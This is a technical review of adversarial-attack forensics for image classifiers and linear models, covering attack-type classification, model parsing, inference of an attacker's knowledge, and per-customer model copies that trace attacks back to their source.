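The defender can sometimes recover the original image, because the attacker may have started from a public photograph or the logs may contain an unaltered upload of the same picture. Finding it is worth some effort, since it moves the defender from the 85% case towards the 99% case. But the copy has to match the original pixel for pixel, because resizing or recompression can change an image more than the attack did.

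Nicholson and Emanuele did not test attackers who try to disguise their method, or attack methods that were absent from the training data. A classifier with 17 labels will assign one of those labels to any attack, even if none of them is correct.

### Gradients or queries

Knowing the attack algorithm would help most in judging whether a model was stolen if it distinguished attacks that need the model's gradients from attacks that need only its outputs. The test sets differ in how much they can show about whether it does.

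| Study | Attacks that use gradients | Attacks that use only queries | Confusion between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goebel and colleagues | FGSM, PGD | None | Untestable |
| Nicholson and Emanuele | FGSM, two versions of PGD | Square | At most 0.6% of test images with the true perturbation; no rate reported with JPEG |

Nicholson and Emanuele put the patch attack in a family of its own. The 0.6% is an upper limit because it includes all the classifier's mistakes. If every mistake had been a Square image labelled as a gradient attack, about 2.6% of the Square images would have been mislabelled, assuming classes of equal size. At 85% accuracy, the same reasoning gives no useful limit. Most of the errors with JPEG fingerprints involved weak attacks and the version of PGD that limits the total change instead of the change per pixel, so confusion with Square may have been rare, but that is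 a guess.

Square is also easy to recognise. It randomly changes square blocks of the image and keeps the changes that help, so its perturbations look blocky. An attack like NES instead estimates the gradient and uses it much as PGD does. Neither study included an attack of this kind, which a defender would most need to recognise to tell black-box from white-box access.

*Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers some indirect evidence on telling white-box from black-box attacks. It covers seven kinds of attack. FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack use gradients. NES, Square and ZO-signSGD use only queries, which NES and ZO-signSGD use to estimate gradients. AutoAttack combines both approaches. Yao and colleagues trained networks to identify the attacked model, not the attack, from a perturbation, so they did not measure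 how often the two groups are confused. But a network trained on NES also worked well on ZO-signSGD and vice versa, and the two formed a cluster separate from the PGD attacks, apparently because estimated gradients leave a distinctive pattern in the perturbation.

A determined attacker may be able to remove that mark. Yao and colleagues allowed 10 queries per gradient estimate, which makes the estimate noisy. An attacker who uses more queries gets closer to the true gradient, so the finished perturbation should look more like one from a white-box attack. However, the extra queries also leave a longer record in the logs.

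### Model parsing

Yao and colleagues call their task model parsing: reading the design of a model from an attack computed on it. They trained small image classifiers that differed in four attributes:

- the architecture, with three networks from the ResNet family and two from the VGG family;
- the kernel size, which is the width in pixels of the window that each filter in the network looks through (3, 5 or 7);
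- the activation function, the rule that turns each unit's total input into its output (ReLU, tanh or ELU);
- the weight sparsity, the share of weights set to zero in order to shrink the network (0%, 37.5% or 62.5%).

All combinations make 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 models. Yao and colleagues attacked each with ten variants of the seven attacks and trained a parsing network on 80% of the results. The test attacks started from other pictures but targeted the same 135 models.

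A perturbation would plausibly carry these attributes because the gradient passes backwards through every layer to reach the pixels. For example, an inactive ReLU unit blocks the gradient completely, while a tanh unit only scales it down, and a larger kernel spreads each unit's influence over more pixels.

The parser has two parts. A denoising network $g$ first estimates the perturbation from the attacked image. A small convolutional network $h$ then reads the estimate and gives four answers, one per attribute. Training adjusts both parts together to minimise, on average over the training images,

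$$\beta\,\lVert g(x') - (x' - x)\rVert_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \ell_{CE}\big(h_i(g(x')),\, y_i\big)$$

The first term penalises errors in the estimated perturbation. The second penalises wrong predictions of the attributes, where $y_i$ is the true value of attribute $i$ and $\ell_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The constant $\beta$, set to 1, balances the two terms. The training set includes the original images, but the trained parser takes only the attacked image as input.

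In one set of tests, every network was a ResNet9 trained on CIFAR-10, and the parser predicted the other three attributes. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The table gives average accuracy for attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead trades off the total size of the change against success.

| Attack | Attacked image only | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
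|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| PGD | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
| ZO-signSGD | 42.5% | 61.2% | 84.9% |
| NES | 40.8% | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| Square | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

For FGSM, estimating the perturbation recovers most of the accuracy a defender loses without the original image. It recovers a little over half for PGD, and a little under half for Carlini and Wagner's attack and the two gradient estimators. Square's perturbations carry almost no information about the model, which makes sense because the attack neither computes nor estimates gradients.

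When the attacked model could be any of the 135, the parser has to get all four attributes right, and guessing would succeed 0.7% of the time. For PGD, the parser succeeded 73.1% of the time from the true perturbation and 46.1% from the estimate. The rates were 82.0% and 72.7% for FGSM, and 79.3% and 19.4% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Weight sparsity was the hardest attribute. From estimated PGD perturbations, the parser got it right 63.9% of the time, compared with 85% to 88% for the other three.

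These results are surprisingly good for such a faint signal, but they required a training set of attacks on 135 specially trained networks. Building such a set is practical for small image classifiers but infeasible for a large commercial model.

### Attacks and models the parser has not seen

Changing the details of an attack between training and testing reduced the parser's accuracy only slightly. When the PGD step size differed, accuracy on the true perturbation stayed at about 89% or higher, compared with 95% when the step sizes matched. Differences in attack strength mattered more, and accuracy fell as the gap between the training and test strengths grew.

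A parser trained on one attack did reasonably well on closely related attacks and poorly on the rest. Attacks that limit the change per pixel, such as FGSM and PGD, formed one group, attacks that limit the total change formed a second, and the two attacks that estimate gradients formed a third. Training on four attacks at once improved results on every type except Square. The parser may therefore be able to read a new attack from a familiar group, but an investigator would first have to know that the attack belongs to that group.

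Accuracy fell more sharply on new architectures. Yao and colleagues write that it "rapidly degrades" when the parser is given attacks computed on an architecture missing from its training set, even though the kernel sizes, activation functions and sparsity levels are all familiar. Adding more architectures to the training set helps with those architectures. If the attacker used a surrogate the defender never thought of, the parser will still give an answer, with no sign that it is wrong.

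Attacks on robust models are also hard to parse. When Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with adversarially trained networks, parsing accuracy was much lower, probably because such networks have weaker input gradients. Adversarial training therefore helps a defender block some transfer attacks but makes the ones that get through harder to parse.

Later work has mostly extended the idea. *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification* (Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues, 2024) classifies the types of attack on systems that recognise speakers by voice, and also identifies the attacked model. Yao and colleagues published their study at a computer-vision conference in 2025. *SHERLOC* (2026), which tries to infer an attacker's characteristics from observed attacks, still calls RED an emerging area. No independent group seems to have repeated the parsing experiment.

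### Whose gradients?

A defender who suspects theft needs to distinguish three findings: the attacker used gradients, the gradients were computed from a model like the defender's, and they were computed from the defender's own parameters.

Gradient use is the easiest thing to establish from an adversarial image, at least when the alternative is an attack like Square. It is not evidence against a transfer attack, because transfer attackers also compute gradients, using a surrogate model, as in *Defense That Attacks* (2025). An investigator who correctly identifies PGD learns only that the attacker had some model, which could have been a free download.

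Model parsing can show that the gradients came from a model like the defender's, provided that the attack and the architecture both resemble the parser's training data. When Yao and colleagues tested parsing on transfer attacks among the 27 ResNet9 models, the parser tended to identify the model on which the attacker had computed the perturbation, not the one that received it. If the parser identifies a design clearly different from the defender's, that is evidence against theft, since someone holding the defender's parameters would have little reason to compute the attack on a different model.

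A match is harder to interpret, because attackers without the target's parameters also want a surrogate that resembles it. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that attacks worked better on average when the surrogate and target either both had defences against adversarial examples or both lacked them. Query-based attacks can also produce a match. NES, for example, estimates the target's own gradient, so its perturbations carry the target's attributes even though the attacker never had the parameters.

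None of these experiments shows that an investigator can trace a perturbation to the defender's own parameters. In the 135-model test, the parser often picked out the right network, but Yao and colleagues used only one network per combination of attributes. The parser could have learned either what ReLU networks with 3 × 3 kernels have in common or the quirks of the one such network it had seen. The correct answer is the same in both cases, so the results don't show which it learned. Goebel and colleagues' results are ambiguous for the same reason, because they used one ResNet50 and one VGG16.

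The transfer results suggest that the surrogates that work best for an attacker, those nearly identical to the target, are also the hardest to distinguish from it. Attacks transferred most easily between networks that differed only in weight sparsity, and the parser confused these networks most often. Yao and colleagues traced both effects to closely aligned gradients, which make an attack on one model work on the other and make the perturbations look alike. When the target differed from the surrogate only in sparsity, it classified 10.9% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 50.1% when only the activation function differed and 66.3% when sparsity, activation function and kernel size all differed.

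A direct test would train many networks of one design on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and have the parser identify which network an attack came from. High accuracy would mean that the parameters leave a detectable trace in the attack. Some owners avoid the problem by giving each holder a deliberately different copy, as a later section describes. Even tracing an attack to the right parameters would not show what the attacker knew or how they learned it.

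The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of what a match is worth at present. Suppose that the logs have ruled out a query-based attack, and that the parser names the defender's exact combination of attributes. Let $r$ be the probability of that answer when the attack came from a model of that design, $q$ the probability when it came from some other design, and $s$ the share of transfer attackers whose surrogate has the defender's design. If a thief uses the stolen model, the likelihood ratio is

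$$\frac{r}{s\,r + (1-s)\,q}$$

For PGD attacks without the original image, $r$ is about 0.46. If the errors spread evenly over the other 134 combinations, $q$ is 0.54/134, or about 0.004. This assumes that the parser would recognise a second network of the same design as easily as the first, which nobody has tested.

If no transfer attacker ever used the defender's design, a match would be over 100 times more probable after a theft than without one. If one in five did, the ratio would be 4.8, and a prior of 1 in 1,000 would rise to about 0.5%. Even a perfect parser could not raise the ratio above $1/s$, where $s$ is the share of transfer attackers who use the defender's design. That limit is 5 in this case. For a defender who built on a popular public architecture, $s$ could well be 0.8, and a match would then multiply the odds of theft by at most 1.25.

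## SHERLOC: why an attack does not fix what the attacker knew

Model parsing tries to identify the design of the network behind an attack. If the model is small enough, an investigator could also try to work out what weights the attacker believed it had and compare them with the true ones. Choi, Ma and Alfeld try something close to this for linear and polynomial models in *SHERLOC* (2026). They rarely recover the attacker's version of the model, because an attacker's choice depends on what they know, what they can change and what they want, and an investigator sees only the combined effect.

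The paper describes an attacker by three things:

- knowledge $\mathcal{K}$, the model that the attacker believes the defender is running, which may be the real one, a surrogate or a bad guess;
- capability $\mathcal{C}$, the changes that the attacker can make to an input;
- objective $\mathcal{O}$, what the attacker wants the output to do.

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017), in *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, give the example of somebody who lies on an insurance application. The applicant has some idea of the insurer's formula, can lie more safely about some answers than others because the insurer checks some of them with third parties, and wants a low premium. In general, for an input $x$, the attacker picks the change

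$$\alpha_{opt} = \arg\max_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{C}}} \; g_{\mathcal{O}}(f_{\mathcal{K}}, x, \alpha)$$

where $\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the set of changes within the attacker's reach, $f_{\mathcal{K}}$ is the believed model and $g_{\mathcal{O}}$ measures the gain.

The defender sees the attack $\alpha$ and tries to infer the $\mathcal{K}$, $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{O}$ behind it. Choi, Ma and Alfeld distinguish reconstructing the attacker's behaviour, which means finding some $\mathcal{K}$, $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{O}$ that would have produced the same attacks, from recovering the attacker, which means finding the true ones. To infer theft, the defender needs the true $\mathcal{K}$, which is what the attacker actually knew.

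### Two attackers who send the same input

Take a model with two input features and one score, $s(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$, so that the true weights are $(2, 1)$. An attacker who believes the weights are $w'$ tries to raise the score as far as a budget allows:

$$\max_{\alpha} \; w'^\top \alpha \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha^\top C \alpha \le c^2$$

The cost matrix $C$ gives the cost of changing each feature, and $c^2$ is the budget. Setting the derivative of $w'^\top\alpha - \lambda\,\alpha^\top C\alpha$ to zero gives $w' = 2\lambda C\alpha$, so the best attack points along $C^{-1}w'$. The attacker changes each feature in proportion to the weight they believe it has, divided by its cost.

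| Believed weights | Cost matrix | Direction of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), correct | diag(1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (1, 1), wrong | diag(1/2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (2, 1), correct | diag(1/2, 1) | (4, 1) |
| (1, 1), wrong | diag(1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The attackers in the top two rows can send identical inputs. The first knows the model and finds both features equally costly to change. The second is wrong about the model but finds the first feature half as costly to change. The attack $\alpha = (2, 1)$ costs the first attacker $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$ and the second $\tfrac12 \cdot 2^2 + 1^2 = 3$, and both choose it if those are their budgets. The true score rises by 5 either way, although the second attacker expected a rise of 3.

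An investigator who assumes equal costs would infer the weights directly from the attack. They would then wrongly conclude that the mistaken attacker knew the model, and would clear the attacker in the third row, who did know it.

If the investigator knows the cost matrix, the ambiguity disappears. Rearranging the formula gives

$$w' \propto C\alpha$$

Suppose an attack moves along $(2, 1)$. If both features cost the same to change, the attacker believed the weights were proportional to $(2, 1)$. If the first feature costs half as much to change as the second, the believed weights were proportional to $(1, 1)$. If the costs are known, one attack is enough to infer these proportions, but not the size of the weights. With equal costs, an attacker who believed the weights were $(4, 2)$ would have made the same attack.

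Knowing the attacker's limits helps less when they apply to each feature separately, a case that *SHERLOC* also covers. The attacker then pushes each feature to its upper limit if they believe its weight is positive and to its lower limit otherwise, so the attack reveals only the signs of the weights they believe the model has. The fast gradient sign attack on the digit classifier reveals 784 signs in this way, but a logistic regression that someone else trained on the same public digits has mostly the same signs.

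### The theorem

The general result covers linear models with any number of outputs, $f(x) = Mx$. The attacker believes the matrix is $M'$ and weighs changes in the outputs with a matrix $W$:

$$\max_{\alpha} \; (M'\alpha)^\top W (M'\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha^\top C \alpha \le c^2$$

Alfeld and colleagues solved this problem in 2017. With $W = V^\top V$, $C = G^\top G$ and $u = G\alpha/c$, the problem becomes finding the vector $u$ of length at most 1 that the matrix $VM'G^{-1}$ stretches most. That vector is the matrix's leading right-singular vector $s_1$, so the best attack is $\alpha = c\,G^{-1}s_1$. Their attacker has full knowledge of the model, which the defender publishes, so $M' = M$. The 2026 paper instead treats $M'$ as unknown.

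According to its theorem, for a linear model and any attack $\alpha$,

$$\forall\, \mathcal{K}, \mathcal{C} \;\; \exists\, \mathcal{O}, \qquad \forall\, \mathcal{K}, \mathcal{O} \;\; \exists\, \mathcal{C}, \qquad \forall\, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O} \;\; \exists\, \mathcal{K} \qquad \text{such that } \alpha = \alpha_{opt}(\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O})$$

For any values of two of the attacker's three characteristics, some value of the third makes the observed attack the best choice. The proof constructs that value in each case.

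If the attacker spent the whole budget, any matrix $N$ whose leading right-singular vector is $G\alpha/c$ gives a belief $M' = V^{-1}NG$. Then $VM'G^{-1} = N$, so the formula returns $\alpha$.

To find an objective, set $V = NGM'^{-1}$, which again turns the product into $N$. This requires $M'$ to be invertible, so the model needs as many outputs as inputs. A forecaster in the 2017 paper qualifies. It uses a stock's Wednesday and Thursday prices to predict its Friday and Saturday prices. With equal costs, an attacker who cares almost entirely about Friday's forecast changes the two input prices in the ratio −1 to 1.5, and one who cares almost entirely about Saturday's uses −1.5 to 1.25. A model that outputs a single score doesn't qualify. Its objective is one positive number, and changing that number never changes the direction of the attack.

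To find a capability that makes $\alpha$ optimal, Choi, Ma and Alfeld set the amount of budget each change uses equal to what the attacker gains from it. Every attack that uses the whole budget, including $\alpha$, is then equally good, so $\alpha$ is only tied for best. The tie is easy to break by making changes in all other directions use slightly more of the budget. This only requires that the believed model responds to $\alpha$ at all.

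That last construction weakens an inference of theft the most. For any attack that shifts the true model's output, there are costs under which a fully informed attacker would have chosen exactly that attack. For almost any mistaken belief about the model, there are also costs under which an attacker who held that belief would have chosen it. So unless the investigator has some independent idea of the attacker's costs, the attack is equally consistent with an attacker who stole the model and one who never had access to it.

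The paper concludes from the theorem that even a defender who knows two of the characteristics exactly cannot, in general, determine the remaining one. This is stronger than the theorem, which shows that an explanation exists but not that there is more than one. The conclusion does not hold for a single score with a known cost matrix, where there is only one believed direction, as the example showed. It does hold with two or more outputs, because the attack fixes one singular vector of $N$ and leaves the rest free.

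### Why curved models reveal more

The best attack on a linear model is the same for every input, so observing a thousand attacks gives no more information than observing one.

The gradient of a nonlinear polynomial score changes with the input. Suppose that an attacker believes the score is $x_1^2 + x_1x_2 + x_2^2$ and again finds the first feature half as costly. Small attacks at the inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ then point along $(4,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$. Now suppose that the attacker has equal costs and some other belief of the form $ax_1^2 + hx_1x_2 + bx_2^2$. To match the attacks at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the belief must have $a = 2h$ and $b = h/2$. The attack at $(1,1)$ would then point along $(5,2)$ instead of $(2,1)$. Three attacks therefore rule out equal costs here, which no number of attacks could do in the linear case.

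### What the experiments recovered

The method looks for the attacker whose best attacks lie closest to the observed ones. Let $a_i$ be the attack that the defender saw on input $x_i$, and $b_i$ the best attack on that input for a candidate attacker. The search adjusts the candidate's knowledge, capability and objective to make the total distance as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert a_i - b_i \rVert_2$$

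Each step of the search must solve the attacker's problem for all $k$ attacked inputs. Choi, Ma and Alfeld ran the search on ridge regression, logistic regression and logistic regression over polynomial features, using synthetic data and three real datasets.

They score reconstruction and recovery separately. In both cases 1 is perfect and 0 means no improvement on the defender's starting guess. A negative recovery score means that the estimate ended up further from the truth than the guess. They count a reconstruction score of 0.95 or more as success, and every setting on synthetic data reached it. Recovery was another matter:

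| Input features | Capability, linear | Capability, polynomial | Objective, linear | Objective, polynomial | Knowledge, linear | Knowledge, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.02–0.34 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.20 | – |
| 8 | 0.17 | – | 0.20 | – | 0.02 | – |
| 12 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.46–0.50 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.64–0.72 |

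The polynomials have degree 2, and a dash marks an untested setting. The linear capability scores come from a version of the method that is given the eigenvalues of the cost matrix, which describe how unequal the attacker's costs are. This version only has to find the directions those costs apply to, but with 16 features it still learns almost nothing.

For polynomial models, the defender can infer the attacker's capability and objective almost completely from the attacks. Knowledge, the part that matters for theft, is harder to recover. With 12 features, its score was 0.46 to 0.48 after 100 observed attacks and 0.49 to 0.50 after either 1,000 or 5,000, so more evidence barely helps, and roughly half the distance between the starting guess and the attacker's real belief remains. The paper's formulation for nonlinear models even assumes that the defender knows the attacker's true capability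 and objective while inferring the knowledge. Part of the shortfall may be information that no attack contains. A degree-2 polynomial on 12 features has 90 coefficients besides its constant, and neither the constant nor the overall scale affects which change is best for the attacker.

If anything, these figures overstate how well the method works, because for each synthetic setting the paper reports the best version that passed the reconstruction test. The polynomial results with many features also come from fewer trials, so the apparent improvement from 12 to 16 features may not mean much.

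Real data gave worse results. On a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, a linear model's attacker was reconstructed perfectly, but the capability score was −11.7, meaning the inferred capability was far worse than the starting guess. On pendigits, a handwritten-digit dataset with 16 features, the polynomial model's knowledge score was 0.38 in the paper's text but 0.31 in a table.

### Defending without identifying the attacker

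The inferred attackers were still useful. Choi, Ma and Alfeld trained models with a penalty for the harm that an expected attacker would do, using in turn the starting guess $A_0$, the inferred attacker $\hat{A}$ and the true attacker $A^*$. If $D$ measures how well the resulting model withstands the real attacks, the defensive gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{D(\hat{A}) - D(A_0)}{D(A^*) - D(A_0)}$$

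Inferring the attacker's knowledge gave a gain of 0.89 to 1.00, which the paper summarises as about 90 to 100% of what perfect information would have achieved. On the linear pendigits model, the gain was 0.95 to 0.97 even though the knowledge score was close to zero. This makes sense because the defence only needs to know which way the attacker will push, and attackers who are impossible to tell apart push the same way. Inferring the attacker's objective gave a gain of 0.72 to 1.05, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 for a control with the same background information but without any observed attacks.

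The possible gains were small in absolute terms. Knowing the true attacker added between 0.02 and 0.065 to the probability that the pendigits models gave to the correct class. For capability, the possible improvement was generally below 0.02, which is too small to interpret.

A defender can also skip the inference. Alfeld and colleagues looked for the action that best limits the worst possible attacker, and tested this on forecasters for ten futures markets. Verifying the price on the most useful day cut the worst-case loss by 78% to just over 97%. The defender had to know the attacker's constraints, but not the target or the motive.

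### Scope, and the classifiers that seem to do better

All of these results are for small models, and the defender already knows the mathematical form of the attacker and only has to find the values. A real attacker who stops early, adds noise or pursues a different kind of goal would not fit that form. The method is also given the clean inputs, so the exact perturbation is known. Alfeld and colleagues had assumed that the defender does not have the clean input, because a defender who did could simply undo the attack. For images, estimating the perturbation is a separate problem, which Gong and colleagues built their denoiser to address.

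Deep networks are much more curved than degree-2 polynomials, so attacks on them might reveal more about the attacker's model, but the networks also have far more parameters to recover. The theorem doesn't apply to deep networks, and I would not use the polynomial scores to predict results for them in either direction.

This is consistent with the results of classifiers that identify the attack method correctly more than nine times in ten, as the one by Goebel and colleagues did. Such a classifier picks from a closed list, with attack limits and objectives that the experimenters set in advance. If it is trained on the two attackers in the table of four for whom both features are equally easy to change, it will separate them perfectly, because one pushes along $(2,1)$ and the other along $(1,1)$. If it is then given an attack by the mistaken attacker for whom the first feature is easier to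 change, it will attribute the attack to the informed attacker with full confidence. Adding that mistaken attacker to the list doesn't help, because no classifier can do better than guessing between two sources of identical attacks.

### From believed weights to theft

Sometimes an investigator can roughly estimate the attacker's costs, for instance because the defender knows which answers on a form it verifies. The believed weights then become evidence, and the investigator has to judge how closely a surrogate would have matched them anyway.

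One version of *SHERLOC* assumes that the attacker trained a surrogate on a separate sample from the same population as the defender's data. For linear regression, the surrogate's weights then follow a normal distribution whose spread the defender can estimate. This provides most of what is needed to tell a stolen model from a surrogate, because stolen weights would match the defender's exactly, while a surrogate's would differ by the sampling error.

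In the two-feature model, suppose each weight has a standard error of 0.1 in both the defender's model and the surrogate. The ratio of the two weights is 2 in the defender's model, and a surrogate's ratio typically differs from it by about 0.32. If the investigator can infer from the attack, to within 0.01, what ratio the attacker believed, a surrogate would match that closely only about 2.5% of the time, and a match would have a likelihood ratio of about 40. But if the investigator knows the relative costs only to within 10%, the inferred ratio is uncertain by ±0.2. A surrogate would then match about 45% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would drop to roughly 2.

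The investigator would also have to remove that version's preference, among equally good explanations, for believed models that resemble the defender's own. This preference is reasonable for building a defence, but it biases the estimate towards the finding that a theft investigation is supposed to test.

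## Different copies for different holders: tracing an attack to its source

Investigators struggle to tell which model an attack came from, partly because the candidate models are so alike. A model's owner can make them easier to tell apart by giving each customer or device a slightly different copy and recording who has which. An attack computed on one copy may then contain features that identify that copy. Cryptographers call the same idea traitor tracing. For example, a pay-TV company gives every decoder its own key, so a key found in a pirate decoder identifies the subscriber who leaked it.

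Tracing is harder for models, because an adversarial image contains no part of the copy used to make it. The copy's mark has to carry over into the perturbation in a form the investigator can read.

### A secret key in each network

Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Sitatapatra*, start from a firm that sells the same vision system in cheap home cameras and in cameras for bank vaults. An attacker could buy a home camera, develop an adversarial image on it and then use the image at the bank. To prevent this, they build a secret key into each network. The key is a polynomial and a threshold $t$ that restrict the network's activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next:

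$$f_k(x) = a_n x^n + \dots + a_1 x + a_0 \le t$$

Training penalises activations that break this rule, so the trained network's activations rarely break it on ordinary images. An adversarial image made on a network with another key may break it and set off an alarm. A second component multiplies the channels of each layer by random factors derived from the key, which makes the gradients of different copies differ more.

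While looking at the alarms, Shumailov and colleagues noticed that they could often tell which network an image came from. To test this with four keys, they trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on 5,000 adversarial images and had it name the source of 10,000 others. It was right 72% of the time for FGSM, against 25% by chance. When the test also included Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, accuracy fell to 40%.

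Most of the FGSM errors involved two nearly identical keys. If activations cannot be negative, $2x^2+3x+5<6$ allows values up to about 0.28 and $2x^2+4x+5<6$ up to about 0.22. The classifier recognised 72% of the images from the first key and 35% from the second, compared with about 90% for each of the other two keys. Counting the similar pair as one key would bring overall accuracy to roughly 90%.

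On the mixed attacks, the classifier was right 81% to 85% of the time when it attributed an image to one of the two distinctive keys, but it identified fewer than 30% of the images that came from them. It attributed more than half of all the images to $2x^2+4x+5<6$, and only 30% of those attributions were correct. An investigator would need to know how often the classifier is right when it picks each key, because the average accuracy doesn't show this difference.

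The added components increase computation by 0.64% to 7.45%. It is unclear how much the keys reduce accuracy on clean images, because Shumailov and colleagues report identical figures, to two decimal places, for the networks with and without keys. They do say that strict keys make training harder, which limits how many well-separated keys an owner can use. They suggest a separate key for each bank, but only a few dozen for the mass market. If thousands of home cameras share a key, tracing an attack to that key would not identify a holder.

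They also repeated some attacks with gradients estimated from queries. On a small CIFAR-10 network, a copy with a different key correctly classified 42% of the projected gradient descent images when the attack used true gradients, and 44% when it used estimates. How well an attack transfers between copies is therefore weak evidence of whether the attacker read the parameters.

### Copies with different weak points

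Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, consider an attacker who owns a self-driving car. The attacker tests altered road signs on that car, perhaps 10,000 times, seeing only the labels its model returns, and then puts up a sign that works and waits for other cars to pass. The researchers aim to make each car's copy of the model so different that the sign fools only the attacker's own car.

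Each copy adds the output of its own small component to the output of the shared classifier. In the most effective version, this component compares the image with secret random patterns, a different set for each class. Its scores rise and fall steeply as the pixels change, so an attack that takes the quickest route to a wrong label mostly changes these scores. Another copy has different patterns, so the same change usually fails there.

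Zhang, Xu and colleagues made ten copies from each of ten base networks and tried attacks found on one copy against the others. The table gives the share that also worked on another copy.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, separately trained | CIFAR-10, secret patterns | Traffic signs, separately trained | Traffic signs, secret patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 5.5% | 3.7% | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| HopSkipJump | 5.8% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
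| GeoDA | 27.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% | 8.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 96.3% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.8% to 95.3% on traffic signs. Each new copy needed 2 KB of storage and no training, while training a separate network took over an hour. A simpler version needs no added component and mixes each class's score with that of a randomly chosen partner class, but attacks transferred between its copies more often than between separately trained networks in five of the six tests.

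The paper proposes tracing as a future use and does not measure it. The obvious method is to run a captured image on every copy and see which ones it fools. With ten copies and an independent 2.5% chance of fooling each of the others, the image would fool only the copy it was made from about 80% of the time. With 1,000 copies, it would also fool about 25 others.

A bigger problem is that investigators usually have an image because it fooled a victim's copy of the model. The image has already worked on a copy other than its source, so it is among the minority that this method cannot trace. To trace such attacks, an owner needs a mark that still identifies the source copy when the attack works on other copies.

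### A component designed to attract the attack

Such a mark was the goal of Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*. Each copy $M_i$ combines a shared classifier $C$ with its own small network, the tracer $T_i$:

$$M_i(x) = C(x) + \alpha\, T_i(x)$$

They first train one tracer so that slight noise in the image greatly changes its output. An attacker who looks for small changes with a large effect will tend to alter the tracer's output. The other tracers are the same network with its outputs in a different order, chosen so that no two orders agree in more than one place. In one test with five copies, investigators could trace 31.8% of attacks when the tracer reacted weakly to noise, and 98.0% at the best setting.

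$C$ gives each class a score between 0 and 1, the tracer's outputs lie between −1 and 1, and $\alpha$ was at most 0.15 in the tracing tests. The tracer can therefore change the gap between two classes' scores by at most $2 \times 0.15 = 0.3$. If $C$ scores the right class more than 0.3 above every other class, the tracer cannot change the prediction, which explains why ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.05 to 0.75 percentage points.

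To trace an attack, the owner runs the captured image through every copy. For each one, the owner notes the class $a$ with the highest score, presumably the attacker's wrong label, and the runner-up $c$, presumably the original label. The source is the copy with the largest value of

$$T_i(x')[a] - T_i(x')[c]$$

Suppose there are four classes, the attack turned class 2 into class 1, and the tracer's outputs for the captured image, before any reordering, are $(0.8, -0.7, 0.1, -0.1)$. Copy A keeps this order, so its first output minus its second is $0.8 - (-0.7) = 1.5$. Copy B moves everything one place to the left, giving $(-0.7, 0.1, -0.1, 0.8)$ and a difference of −0.8. Copy C moves everything two places to the left and gets 0.2. The owner would name copy A, which has the largest difference, because an attacker working on that copy needed to raise the tracer's first output and lower its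 second.

Fang and colleagues tested five copies, so a random guess would pick the right one 20% of the time. They used 1,000 successful attacks per setting, and the ranges cover six combinations of network and dataset.

| Attack | Correctly traced, $\alpha = 0.05$ | Correctly traced, $\alpha = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 80.6–97.3% | 93.4–98.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 81.7–95.2% | 90.2–97.5% |
| QEBA | 73.1–94.4% | 92.7–98.0% |
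| SurFree | 70.0–85.7% | 93.3–95.9% |

All four attacks use only the labels the model returns. SurFree explores the shape of the decision boundary without estimating a gradient, which may be why a weak tracer attracts it less.

An investigator should expect worse results than these averages. In the tests that Fang and colleagues broke down further, they traced every attack that failed on the other copies, so all the errors came from attacks that also worked on other copies. With $\alpha = 0.15$, 108 of the 1,000 HopSkipJump images did so, and they traced 81 of these, or 75%, compared with 97.3% overall. For QEBA, they traced 322 of 342, or 94%. These are still good results for images that fool several models, but they are the relevant figures when a victim reports an attack.

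### How many copies can an owner tell apart?

With more copies, the owner has more chances to name the wrong one. Fang and colleagues found that tracing accuracy stayed above 96% with ten copies in their easiest setting, a ResNet18 image network trained on CIFAR-10. Their method of reordering outputs allows at most $K(K-1)$ copies for $K$ classes, or 90 for CIFAR-10. They propose scrambling the tracer's input to allow more copies.

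Nobody has published results for 90 copies. If each extra copy adds an equal and independent chance of a mistake, 98% accuracy with five copies implies roughly $0.98^{89/4}$, or 64%, with 90. The true figure is probably higher, because the same rule predicts slightly less than the reported accuracy at ten copies. Even so, a company with thousands of customers should not rely on results from five copies.

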